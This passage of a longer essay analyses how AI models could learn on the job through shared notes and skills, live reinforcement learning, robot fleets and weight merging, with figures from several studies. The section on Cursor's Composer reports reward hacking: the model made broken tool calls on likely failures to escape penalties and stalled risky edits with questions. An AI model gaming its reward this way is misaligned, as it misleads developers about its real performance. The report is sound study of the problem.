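Patel concludes that the economics of personal weights strongly favour big organisations, but only if a company's knowledge needs full weight updates rather than a low-rank adapter. A rank-8 adapter can change what a matrix does in only eight independent ways, which may well be enough to learn one laboratory's slides. If that is also enough for most of what a firm teaches its model, small firms can afford local adaptation as easily as large ones.

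### What customers give up

Low serving costs don't help a customer that has too little experience to learn from. Suppose an agent needs to see 200 examples of a failure before it learns to avoid it, and the failure occurs once in 10,000 refunds. A retailer that handles 2,000 refunds a day would need 1,000 days, while fifty such retailers that pooled their records would need 20 days. If the failure has the same cause everywhere, each retailer that keeps its lessons private takes almost three years to learn what it could have learned within a month. If the cause differs from shop to shop, the other forty-nine retailers' records won't help much. When a provider can't tell in advance which case applies, choosing between local and pooled learning is a statistical problem.

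Local learning also makes it harder to change provider. Patel points out that a programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code without losing anything. Once a model has improved through months of work for one organisation, leaving it would be like replacing a trained employee with a new one. He expects providers to use this to charge much higher margins. Firms will see this coming, but they may have to accept it or go without a model that improves. Patel also thinks providers may offer discounts to customers who let them train on their work, or withhold the best models from those who refuse.

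Nadella's own advice runs into this difficulty. In January he wanted firms to put their tacit knowledge into weights they control. By June, according to The Decoder, his test was whether a company could replace the base model without losing the knowledge it had built on top. Replacing the model would lose any tacit knowledge stored in an adapter or a fork, while notes, which can be kept, can't hold that kind of knowledge. As Pathways AI observes, a firm that uses both Claude and ChatGPT can give them the same notes but would have to pay each provider separately for weight training.

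A firm that replaces its AI model is better off than an employer who loses a trained worker, because it can keep the records of the old model's work and use them to train the new one. Nadella recommends this, and tells firms to store their context and memory separately from any model. But he complains that AI companies' terms restrict distillation, so a firm may not be free to train a new model on everything the old one wrote.

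Microsoft's licence also makes customers dependent on Microsoft. *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that customers may run the licensed MAI weights only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Sofi argues in the competition-policy magazine ProMarket that a firm needs to be able to move its whole learning system between cloud providers, including its data, its tests and the record of which answers worked. Under Microsoft's terms, a firm that left Azure could take its records but could not keep running the model it had trained on them.

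## The case for shared notes and periodic retraining instead of live weight updates

Lessons stored as text avoid this kind of dependence. Supporters of the third view think notes can also carry lessons across a whole fleet, while each new model learns from the previous model's records. In the refund example, a shared note could get the correct date format to every copy overnight. The next model might learn a broader habit from months of refund records, such as checking which format a tool expects before first calling it.

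### Notes now, new weights later

*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out this view in detail. It describes how a model could learn on the job even if nobody finds a good way to update weights during use. After each task, the model would write two kinds of notes. Short memories, such as a company's preference for messages in German, would stay in the context of every later copy. Longer documentation of what the model did and found out would stay on disk, where copies could look things up when needed.

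The author uses invented numbers to estimate whether the memories would fit in the context window. A model with a window of a million tokens might need half of it for the task, leaving 500,000 for memories. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of new memories per task, the space would last 50 days. By then the provider may have released a new model, which would inherit the files and shorten them. If the model added only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

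This calculation is for a single deployment. A thousand copies that each added 10,000 tokens a day would fill the same space in 72 minutes. Most of those notes would repeat one another, as the thousand notes about the date format would. A fleet that pools lessons as text therefore needs to merge duplicates and show each copy only the notes relevant to its task.

Current models also write and use notes less well than the plan requires. The writer has to guess what a new copy won't know, and the reader has to recognise when a note is irrelevant. The author reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note about apples where it didn't belong, while Claude ignored it. The proposed remedy is to train models on note-taking directly. One copy finishes a task and writes memories m, and then n other copies attempt further tasks with m in their context. A simple version of the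 reward is

R(m) = (s₁(m) + … + sₙ(m)) / n − λ|m|,

where sᵢ(m) is the score of the i-th later copy, |m| is the length of the memories and λ sets the penalty for length. The author would draw about 89% of the later tasks from the same line of work, 10% from unrelated work, and 1% from exact repeats. The unrelated tasks would teach copies to ignore notes that don't apply. The author describes this as a sketch and has not tested it.

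Under this plan, the model's general ability improves only when the provider trains a new one, and what the new model learns depends on which records go into its training. Suppose a model with weights w writes the text y with probability p(y; w). If the provider trained it on its own unselected output, the average gradient would be

Σ p(y; w) ∇ log p(y; w) = ∇ Σ p(y; w) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible texts. On average, then, a model learns nothing from rereading what it wrote. A record is useful for the parts that the model didn't write, such as the payment tool's error message, or because somebody selected it. A provider that keeps the refunds that worked and discards the rest does teach the next model something. If it counts a refund as successful when the shopper never received the money, it teaches that mistake too.

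*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* objects instead that periodic retraining is not continual learning. In its example, Anthropic collects successful sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code, and adds them to the training of a new model every month. The essay accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents. The LessWrong post responds that the difference shrinks as the interval between releases gets shorter, and that releasing a new model every day or every hour would work just like having a model that learns continually.

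At today's retraining intervals, the difference is still large. A reader of the post noted in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a knowledge cutoff of May 2025, so anything that people or copies had published since then could reach the model only through its context. The same reader recommended putting documentation on public websites, where developers collect training text, so that each new model would be trained on it. Anyone can pool lessons this way, provided the owner of the lessons is willing to publish them.

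### Patel's saxophone

Patel criticized teaching by notes in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in June 2025. A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away after one mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice, and fails, so the teacher improves the notes for the following student. No child would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Yet Patel thinks this is the only way users can teach a language model.

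Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel that AI doesn't need to learn the way people do. *do we need models to be continuous learners?*, a summary of the exchange, mentions his comparison with a Boeing 747, which flies without imitating a bird. A commenter on Interconnects thought that Patel used "continual learning" to mean lasting changes to a model's weights, while Lambert's "memory" was closer to what a model picks up from its context. If a capable model can find and read the right records when it needs them, it may not matter to the user that its weights stayed the same.

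Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responds to the example itself in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). He points out that a model can read hundreds of thousands of words of notes, look up far more, build tools, and hand parts of a task to other copies. He also notes that the teacher can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary. This is an advantage over human teaching. Because all copies start from the same weights, a provider can test a note repeatedly on the same model that will use it and keep the wording that works best.

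But better wording doesn't remove Patel's difficulty, because a note can only direct abilities that its reader already has. "Send dates as year-month-day" works because every copy can already write a date that way, but describing the right breath pressure to a beginning saxophonist doesn't give her control over her breath. Mowshowitz would get around this by putting the skill in a program. He is confident that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write one that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The language model could then run the program, though it still couldn't play the saxophone itself. This works for skills that someone can express as code and test, so it may not help with handling an angry shopper.

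Patel's example of writing an essay with a model's help is harder to settle. The model's suggestions are bad for the first four paragraphs, and he rewrites each one and shows the model the result. Its suggestions then become good, but the improvement disappears when the session ends. Mowshowitz proposes saving a set of such rewrites and loading them at the start of each session. This is plausible, because the model already learned Patel's style from examples in its context. Examples can also convey things that nobody could put into instructions. The biologist could save several hundred labelled pictures of macrophages and background dots, and a copy that can read images might learn from them without her explaining the difference.

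Summaries are a weaker substitute because they can omit important details. Patel complains that Claude Code, after summarising a long session, will undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason in a code comment, though he doesn't know whether that would work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments Mowshowitz quotes, also disagreed with Patel. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own work could do the same. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own results and learn less from each one, but are improving at both. In June 2025, he also thought that something other than missing job knowledge limited models at most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example,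 he thought they often failed because they were poor agents or became confused. If that is right, a better model will often help a customer more than any lesson from the other forty-nine retailers.

### How copies load a shared skill

A shared skill is usually a small folder of files. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Anthropic's skill for PDF documents, which contains a main file of instructions, a second file about forms, and some helper scripts. A copy of the model can start with just a skill's name and description. If these match the task, it loads the main file, and if it has a form to fill in, it also opens the file about forms.

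Loading in stages lets a fleet keep many more notes than fit in one context window. If a description takes 100 tokens, the 500,000 tokens in the earlier example can hold 5,000 descriptions, and each can point to files of any length. But a copy may overlook a useful skill if its description is vague, or load the wrong one if a description is too broad. Xia and colleagues also observe that opening the instructions doesn't show that the copy followed them.

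In a comparison of eight existing systems against the functions a complete skill system needs, most could distribute skills, choose among them and control what a copy does with them. Of the 15 functions that a system had only partly, or that its documents didn't establish, 14 concerned recording how copies used a skill and turning the results into improvements. If a retailer has a good note on refunds, for example, many products can give it to every copy, but few have a complete process for improving the note after a thousand refunds.

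### SkillClaw

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe an automatic process of this kind. The team works at Alibaba and released the paper in April 2026. Their system serves people who run OpenClaw, an openly available agent, or similar software. It repeats five steps each day:

1. The system records every session and uploads it. The record includes the request, each tool call, the tools' replies and errors, the user's reactions and the final answer. The intermediate steps matter because a wrong date format or a skipped check may not be visible in the final answer.
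2. It groups sessions by the skill that the copy used, and puts sessions without a skill in a separate group. If many users ran the same skill with different results, the comparison shows where it works and where it fails.
3. An agent called the evolver reads each group. It can refine the skill, create a new one, or skip the group if the evidence is too weak. It uses the successful sessions to decide what to leave alone and the failed ones to decide what to correct.
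4. At night, idle user machines run the old and new versions on tasks from that day. A model compares the results, and the system keeps the new version only if it did better.
5. The system sends the accepted skills to all users for the next day.

Under its instructions, the evolver should not change a skill because a copy failed to follow it. If the refund skill already gives the right date format and a copy ignored it, the evolver should leave the text unchanged. It should also keep its edits small and preserve facts such as addresses, file paths and formats unless several sessions show that they have changed.

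The experiment simulated eight users giving their agents tasks over six days. The tasks came from WildClawBench, a set of 60 long tasks in six categories. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max model was used for every step, including the skill revisions and the nightly comparisons. Ma and colleagues report results for four of the six categories.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain in points | Days on which the score rose |
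|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | Day 2 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 11.82 | Days 2 and 4 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | Day 2 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | 8.00 | Day 5 |

These scores can't fall, because the system keeps the best set of skills found so far and carries its score forward. The social interaction score stays at exactly 60.34% for five days, which would be very unlikely if the team had measured it again each day. Keeping the best score can produce a rise even when nothing has improved. If six measurements of an unchanged system vary at random with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the six will on average be about 6 points above the first.

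This seems to have happened, judging by the nightly logs. Across four categories and six nights, the system had 24 chances to accept new skill text and did so six times. Two other nights count as accepted, although no skill had changed, because the same skills scored higher when retested. In those retests, search and retrieval rose from 30.00% to 34.55%, and safety and alignment from 24.00% to 32.00%. So all of the reported gain in safety, and more than a third of the gain in search, followed a retest rather than a new lesson. If the same skills can score 8 points higher on a second attempt, the 6-point gain in social interaction is also weak evidence.

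The remaining gains came mostly from a few simple changes on the first night. In search, the new skill was an instruction to check that an input file exists before reading it, and in creative work it was an instruction to check the working folder. The accepted social skill replaced a loose description of how to summarise a company's Slack messages with an ordered procedure, and the log lists it under the number of a single benchmark task. Users kept working on the same benchmark, so the skills may partly reflect practice on those tasks. Categories average ten tasks each, so one task going from failure to full marks would add about ten points to a category's score.

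The experiment also had no control in which each of the eight users' agents learned alone, with a private skill store. Without that control, it could not test Ma and colleagues' reasonable argument that a single user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix for one odd case. One user who repeatedly met a missing file might have produced the same skill without the other seven.

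A smaller test on three custom requests shows more about what a written skill can do. After one round of revision, the score rose from 28.3% to 100% for saving a report and from 21.7% to 69.6% for basic extraction, but only from 41.1% to 48.0% for parsing deadlines. The copies had failed to save the report properly because they lacked facts about the environment, such as where to put the file and in what format, which one line of text can supply. Ma and colleagues think deadline parsing improved less because it depends more on nuanced reasoning. Three requests are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the saxophone dispute, since the note helped most where the copy lacked a fact.

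### Shared learning compared with learning alone

*FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the comparison that SkillClaw lacks. Ten simulated customers, or clients, improve one shared skill document without revealing their own sets of questions. In each round, three clients run their tasks with the current document and propose a limited number of edits to named rules, with a summary of what went wrong. A filter removes private details before anything leaves the client. The server combines the edits into a candidate document, and all the clients test it on their own questions that they had set aside. The server publishes the candidate if the combined score does not fall, and the process stops after two rejections in a row.

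For comparison, the team had each client improve its own copy of the starting document using only its own data. They also tested models with no document, and a version in which one process could see all the data used in each round. The tests covered search questions (SearchQA), multiple-choice questions in research-level mathematics (LiveMath), and questions about images of documents (DocVQA). The figures below are percentages of questions answered correctly on separate test sets.

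| Test | Model | No document | Each client alone | Shared document | All data in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| SearchQA | Qwen3.5-flash | 77.7 | 80.1 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| SearchQA | Gemini3-flash | 79.2 | 77.2 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| LiveMath | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| LiveMath | Qwen3.5-flash | 23.2 | 25.6 | 29.6 | 32.8 |
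| LiveMath | Gemini3-flash | 31.2 | 31.2 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| DocVQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 70.9 | 82.8 | 88.5 | 86.4 |
| DocVQA | Qwen3.5-flash | 77.6 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 90.4 |
| DocVQA | Gemini3-flash | 86.6 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 91.4 |

The shared document beat learning alone in all nine comparisons, by 1.6 to 10.1 points and an average of 4.3. Learning alone had added an average of 3.9 points over no document, including whatever the starting document contributed, so sharing roughly doubled the total gain. It also came close to the result with all the data in one place, falling short by a median of 0.8 points.

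This is the most direct evidence in the three experiments that many copies can learn more through shared text than each can learn alone. However, the average depends heavily on two large gains with Gemini3-flash, and the median gain is 2.5 points. Lan and colleagues report one score for each comparison and don't estimate how much it would vary between runs. The clients also worked on similar questions, each with a single right answer. No two clients needed opposite judgements, as the two laboratories do for their slides, so the result probably applies more to lessons like the date format.

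The results also depended on how the server combined the documents. In another version, each client finished its own document before a strong model merged all ten at once. That version always scored below the round-by-round method, and for two of the three models it scored below learning alone on DocVQA. A provider that carelessly merges its customers' notes could leave them worse off than if it had shared nothing.

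A record of failures also helped. The server kept a separate document of observed mistakes and rejected edits, and the program that proposed new edits could read it. When the team withheld the document in the SearchQA test with GPT-5.4-mini, the score fell from 78.6% to 76.9%, close to the 76.1% for learning alone. Without it, clients could use a round proposing edits that others had already tried.

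### Pooling programs as well as notes

Mowshowitz's example of a robot saxophonist suggests that a fleet could pool programs too. *EvolveNet* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the harness, the program around a model that assembles its context, runs its tools, checks results and controls retries. Each client starts from the same harness and changes it to suit its own work. The server then applies some changes to all clients, limits others to the kind of work they came from, and rejects the rest. If the combined program does at least as well as the old one on a set of validation tasks, all clients receive it and start the next round from there. The team ran three rounds with five clients, or three in the competitive programming test, and the model's weights never changed.

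| Test | Test tasks | Original program | Best client's program | Merged program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (BIRD) | 150 | 57.3 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| Data-science code (DS-1000) | 200 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 30 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 66.7 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 40 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Office tasks (ClawEval) | 30 | 65.8 | 70.6 | 74.1 |

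In the best-client column, the server gave every client the highest-scoring program after each round. The clients were still sharing, but only one client's improvements per round, so the column does not show isolated learning. The table therefore shows that merging several clients' improvements did better than copying the best client's. On the data-science test, the clients had between them solved 20 test questions that the shared program couldn't. The merged program solved 18 of those, while no single client had solved more than 12.

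The closest comparison with local adaptation also comes from the data-science test. Nie and colleagues kept the clients' final programs separate and sent each question to the specialist for its software library. The specialists scored 64.0%, and the merged program scored 68.5%. The merged program did better on 15 of the 21 questions where the two methods differed. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The specialists had also received merged programs in earlier rounds, so they hadn't learned in isolation. For one library, Scikit-learn, the specialist did better than the merged program, scoring 62.5% against 58.3%. When the team made every change apply to everyone, the score for that library dropped to 45.8%.

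Some of the larger gains depend on the server accepting a new program even if it only tied with the old one on the validation tasks. The team used the server's recorded decisions to work out what would have happened if ties had been rejected. The data-science score would have been 61.5%, just 2 points above the best client's program, and the competitive programming score would have been 50.0%. There were evidently too few validation tasks to identify the better program reliably, so part of the advantage may be luck.

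The merging method also took longer. On the database test, it reached 70.7% in 6,110 seconds, while a single process that saw all the clients' data reached 68.7% in 1,693 seconds. The gain was three questions out of 150, for more than three times the running time. On this evidence, a provider that is allowed to collect all the records in one place would gain little from merging programs, and the method is more useful when customers won't release their data.

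### Which lessons text can carry

In all three experiments, the clearest successes are procedures and facts about tools. Copies learned to check that a file exists, to use the right port for a service, to save a report in the right place, and to retry a failed database query in the correct dialect. Like the date format, each of these lessons is short and easy to test, and the model already has the abilities it needs to apply it.

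Text can also correct a method. One SkillClaw task was to count the conference papers whose first affiliation was a particular university. The original agent counted any paper that mentioned the university. The revised skill defined "first affiliation" by the layout of the paper's first page and included an instruction to recheck doubtful cases. The model could already read affiliations and only needed to know which one to count. The document-image results in FedSkillGit suggest that such instructions can help even when the task is partly visual.

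The evidence is much weaker for skills that depend on judgement. Deadline parsing barely improved, and none of the experiments tested anything like the biologist's skill with slides or a support worker's sense of when to step in. The experiments' automatic scoring favours lessons whose results a program or another model can check soon afterwards. A copy that handled an angry shopper badly may never find out, so it would have nothing reliable to write down.

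The experiments also don't test periodic retraining. Each used a fixed model for a few days or a few rounds, and none passed its notes to a newer model or trained one on the sessions. EvolveNet repeated its database test with a different model, MiMo-V2.5, and raised the score from 62.7% to 72.7%. This shows that the method works with two models, but because the test started again from the original program, it doesn't show that the second model can use what the first learned.

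A better test of Patel's objection would use the biologist's slides. One copy could receive several hundred labelled images in its context, while the provider trained an adapter for another copy on the same images. Both would then classify new slides from her laboratory. If the copy with the adapter did much better, a provider that wanted to pool this kind of skill would have to change weights, and would need to find out how many such skills it could train into one set of weights.

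## Can one set of weights absorb what many copies learned?

A provider that found ten thousand skills like the biologist's would have to decide whether to train them all into the same weights. Central pooling works only if one model can hold most of what thousands of customers taught it without doing each job noticeably worse. Local adaptation can work even if no single model can do this, because a fork or an adapter has to hold only one firm's lessons, though it must still learn new lessons without losing earlier ones. Under the third view, the weights must absorb a large batch of lessons every few months, when the provider can train on all the records together and test the result before release.

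Training one model on the combined records of many copies has worked in commercial software and on groups of robots. Merging the weight changes of separately trained copies works well when the copies merge often, but usually loses much more performance when they merge only once, at the end of training.

### Learning from a code editor's users

The first model Cursor trained on live use was Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version (a checkpoint) and collect the data for the next training step. Between 25 and 33 million requests arrived in that time.

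Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a one-in-four chance of acceptance. To find out which way to move the weights w, Cursor estimates

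∇J(w) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log p(a | s; w)],

where J is the average reward, s is the user's code, a is the model's action and R is the reward it earned. The average E runs over actions that the current model takes. Once the weights change, the logged suggestions come from an older model and the equation no longer holds exactly. Training on the current model's own behaviour is called on-policy training, and it is the reason Cursor releases checkpoints so quickly.

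The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the same approach for Composer, Cursor's larger model, which edits files and runs commands. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the new checkpoint for lost abilities. If it passes, users receive it about five hours after the cycle began.

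Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or the margins of error, so the two smaller figures are hard to judge.

Neither result shows how much of the gain came from pooling, because Cursor compared new models with earlier ones, not with versions trained separately for each company. A private copy of Tab trained only on one large firm's programmers might have learned the same restraint. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose coding habits can differ from the average.

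Live training also produced reward hacking, behaviour that earns reward without doing what the developer wanted. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

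Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests. They probably are harder to fool with bad code, but in both of these cases the fault lay in how Cursor turned users' behaviour into a score. A fork trained with the same reward could have learned the same tricks, but a pooled model brings them to every user with the next update, and a later update can deliver the correction just as quickly.

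### How much live experience added

Most of Composer's ability comes from training other than live reinforcement learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the training infrastructure, calls live training the cherry on top. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in the same interview that live training is still inefficient. In a simulation, Composer can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the good attempts with the bad ones, but a real user provides only one attempt. Each live update therefore needs a lot of traffic, and expensive chips sit idle while the data comes in. The model must also be good before live training starts, or nobody will use it enough to provide feedback.

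Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with a limited number of bits. He gives that limit as the reason for training Composer only for software engineering inside Cursor. On this view, a model that also learned to handle refunds and read slides would have less room for code. Composer's low running cost shows that specialisation is economical, but not that other skills would crowd out coding. Cursor hasn't published a test of how much coding ability Composer loses when it is also trained on other work.

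Sending the updated weights back to every copy is a smaller problem. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, and each step of its simulated training produced a new one-terabyte snapshot. Reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged at each step, so Cursor and Fireworks sent only the differences, which could be about a twentieth of the full size. The transfer usually took less than a minute, even to clusters on the other side of the world. Cassano says Cursor uses the same technology for its live updates.

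Cursor continued the practice with Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). In August, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* still listed several live-trained checkpoints a day.

### Robots that train one policy

Studies with robots have varied the number of learners directly. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots practised a task with a shared policy, the model that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. People reset the scene after each attempt and recorded success or failure. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the policy more often on the actions taken in those moments. Each robot practised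 for the same length of time, whatever the group's size.

The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that hadn't contributed to its training. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. A blank means they did not test that number of robots.

| Task | Before | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3 | | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | | |
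| Folding clothes | 85.8 | | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | | |
| Charging a phone | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | | |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7 | | | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | |
| Packing a phone | 79.2 | | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 98.3 |

On every task, the smallest group ended up below its starting score, although for flowers and clothes the difference was only two or three attempts. Larger groups did better, but in a day ninety-six robots also collect about six times as much data as sixteen. We therefore can't tell from the study whether larger groups did better because of the variety among robots or the number of attempts. Separating the two would require sixteen robots to practise for six times as long.

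The choice of examples also mattered. Sixteen robots packing phones succeeded 86.7% of the time with the search for similar moments but 64.2% without it, which was below the 79.2% they started with. At that scale, pooling raw records was therefore not enough to improve their success rate.

In an earlier stage of the same study, people corrected a single robot while it assembled stools, and the researchers trained the policy on those corrections. The policy's success rate on two other robots then fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. The researchers suggest that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Supporters of local adaptation could reply that the policy should be judged on the robot that was corrected, but the study did not test it there.

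In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), eight robots learning to move a bowl needed 64 attempts each to reach 80% success (512 in total), four needed 147 each (588), and two needed 325 each (650). A robot training alone needed only about 150 attempts, but it had one unchanging background to learn, while the groups needed a policy that worked in several places. For someone who owns one robot and never moves it, a local policy may be enough and takes fewer total attempts to train.

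Each of these policies learned one task. *SOP* (2026) tested whether a single policy could learn several. Ten robots restocked groceries, folded laundry and assembled boxes for three hours, while people corrected their mistakes. The shared policy then succeeded in 94%, 96% and 98% of attempts. With a different training method, the team also compared a shared policy with specialists on two restocking jobs. On one job, the specialist succeeded in 86% of attempts and the shared policy in 80%. On the other, both succeeded in 75%. The six-point difference is three attempts out of 50, so the test could have missed a moderate loss from sharing a policy.

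SOP also found that more robots learned faster. One robot took 173.6 minutes to bring the restocking policy to 80% success, while four took 71.7 minutes. The four robots used more robot time in total, 4.8 hours compared with 2.9. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) extended shared training to sixteen robots and eight tasks, and one policy reached an average success rate of 95%.

### Merging separately trained copies

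Some customers won't release their records. A copy that learns continually on its own, like the agents in Patel's hive mind, also ends up with changed weights that a provider might want to combine with others. The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). The server sends weights w_t to a group of clients. Client k trains on its own n_k examples, usually for many steps, and returns its new weights w_k. The server then computes

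w_(t+1) = Σ (n_k / n) w_k,

where n is the total number of examples, and sends out the result for another round. With equal amounts of data, this is the same average as in the refund example at the start.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks works only if they started from the same weights, as copies of a deployed model do. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on a different set of images. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but did better than either one alone when they had started from the same weights.

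A model with two weights shows what can go wrong. Both weights start at 0, and copies A and B each learn one lesson.

| What A needs | What B needs | Average of the changes | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Two copies' weight changes can be merged by averaging or adding them. If the copies learned different lessons in different weights, adding keeps both changes in full, while averaging halves each one. If they learned the same lesson in the same weights, averaging gives the right change and adding doubles it. Adding the changes from fifty retailers' copies that had all learned the same date format would make the change fifty times too large. If the two copies need opposite changes to the same weight, the changes cancel under either rule. A real network has billions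 of weights, so it may have another way to store both lessons, but a merge rule that uses only the weight changes won't find it.

### One copy among many

With more copies, averaging weakens a rare lesson further. Suppose only one of N copies learns a lesson that requires moving a weight from 0 to 1, and the others leave it at 0. After one merge, the weight is 1/N. With fifty retailers, the model keeps 2% of the lesson, and with a thousand it keeps 0.1%.

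Repeated rounds can recover the rest. If the copy still has its record, or keeps meeting the same problem, it moves the weight back to 1 in every round. Each merge then closes 1/N of the remaining gap, so after T rounds the model has

1 − (1 − 1/N)^T

of the lesson. Fifty copies need 149 rounds to reach 95%, or 31 days at one round every five hours. A thousand copies need about 3,000 rounds, which would take some 20 months.

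The result is less favourable if the other copies pull the weight back. Suppose copy A's error is (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1, and each of the other 49 copies has an error of 0.01w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. The total error is lowest at w = 1/1.49, or about 0.67. If the copies take one small step between merges, the merged weight gradually approaches this value. But if every copy trains to completion before each merge, A returns 1 and the others return 0, however little their error depends on w, so the average is 0.02 after every round.

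Researchers use the term "client drift" for this movement towards each client's own best weights. The drift grows with the amount of training between merges and with the differences between clients' data. In McMahan and colleagues' digit tests, extra training between merges cut the number of rounds needed by a factor of 35 to 46 when each client had a random mix of digits, but only by a factor of about three when most clients had just two of the ten digits.

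Joint training avoids drift, but it doesn't guarantee that a rare lesson will be kept. If the same example had a thousand copies, the best shared weight would be only 0.09, because the slight preferences of the other 999 copies would together outweigh A's strong one. A provider that wanted to keep A's lesson would have to count A's records more heavily in training or find another way for the model to recognise A's situation.

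Language models can tolerate quite long gaps between merges. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained eight copies on different parts of a collection of web text and merged them every 500 steps. Each merge used the average change in the copies' weights as a gradient and applied it with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. The final model did as well as one whose copies synchronised after every step. This is strong evidence that repeated merging can work when copies learn from broadly similar material, but a retailer's refunds and a laboratory's slides differ much more than two samples of web text.

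### Merging finished specialists

Many published methods merge only once, after each specialist has finished training. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the original model's weights from a specialist's and call the difference a task vector. They add several of these vectors to the original model:

w_merged = w_base + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_N),

where τᵢ is the task vector of specialist i and λ sets how much of each change to apply. With λ = 1 this is the sum in the two-weight example, and with λ = 1/N it is the average. Developers choose a value that does well on test questions.

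*TIES-Merging*, by Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), tries to stop the specialists' changes from cancelling one another. It first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then finds whether the positive or the negative changes have the larger total, and averages only the changes on that side. In the two-weight example, this gives the right answer when A and B learn different lessons or the same one. But if A needs a weight to move by 1 and B needs it to move by −0.8, TIES moves it by 1, which preserves A's lesson and loses B's.

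Yadav and colleagues tested this with eight image classifiers, each trained for a different task such as recognising road signs or satellite photographs. The table shows average accuracy over the eight tasks.

| Version | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate specialists | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| One model trained on all eight datasets | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| TIES merge | 73.6% | 86.0% |
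| Scaled sum of task vectors | 70.1% | 84.5% |
| Plain average | 65.8% | 79.6% |

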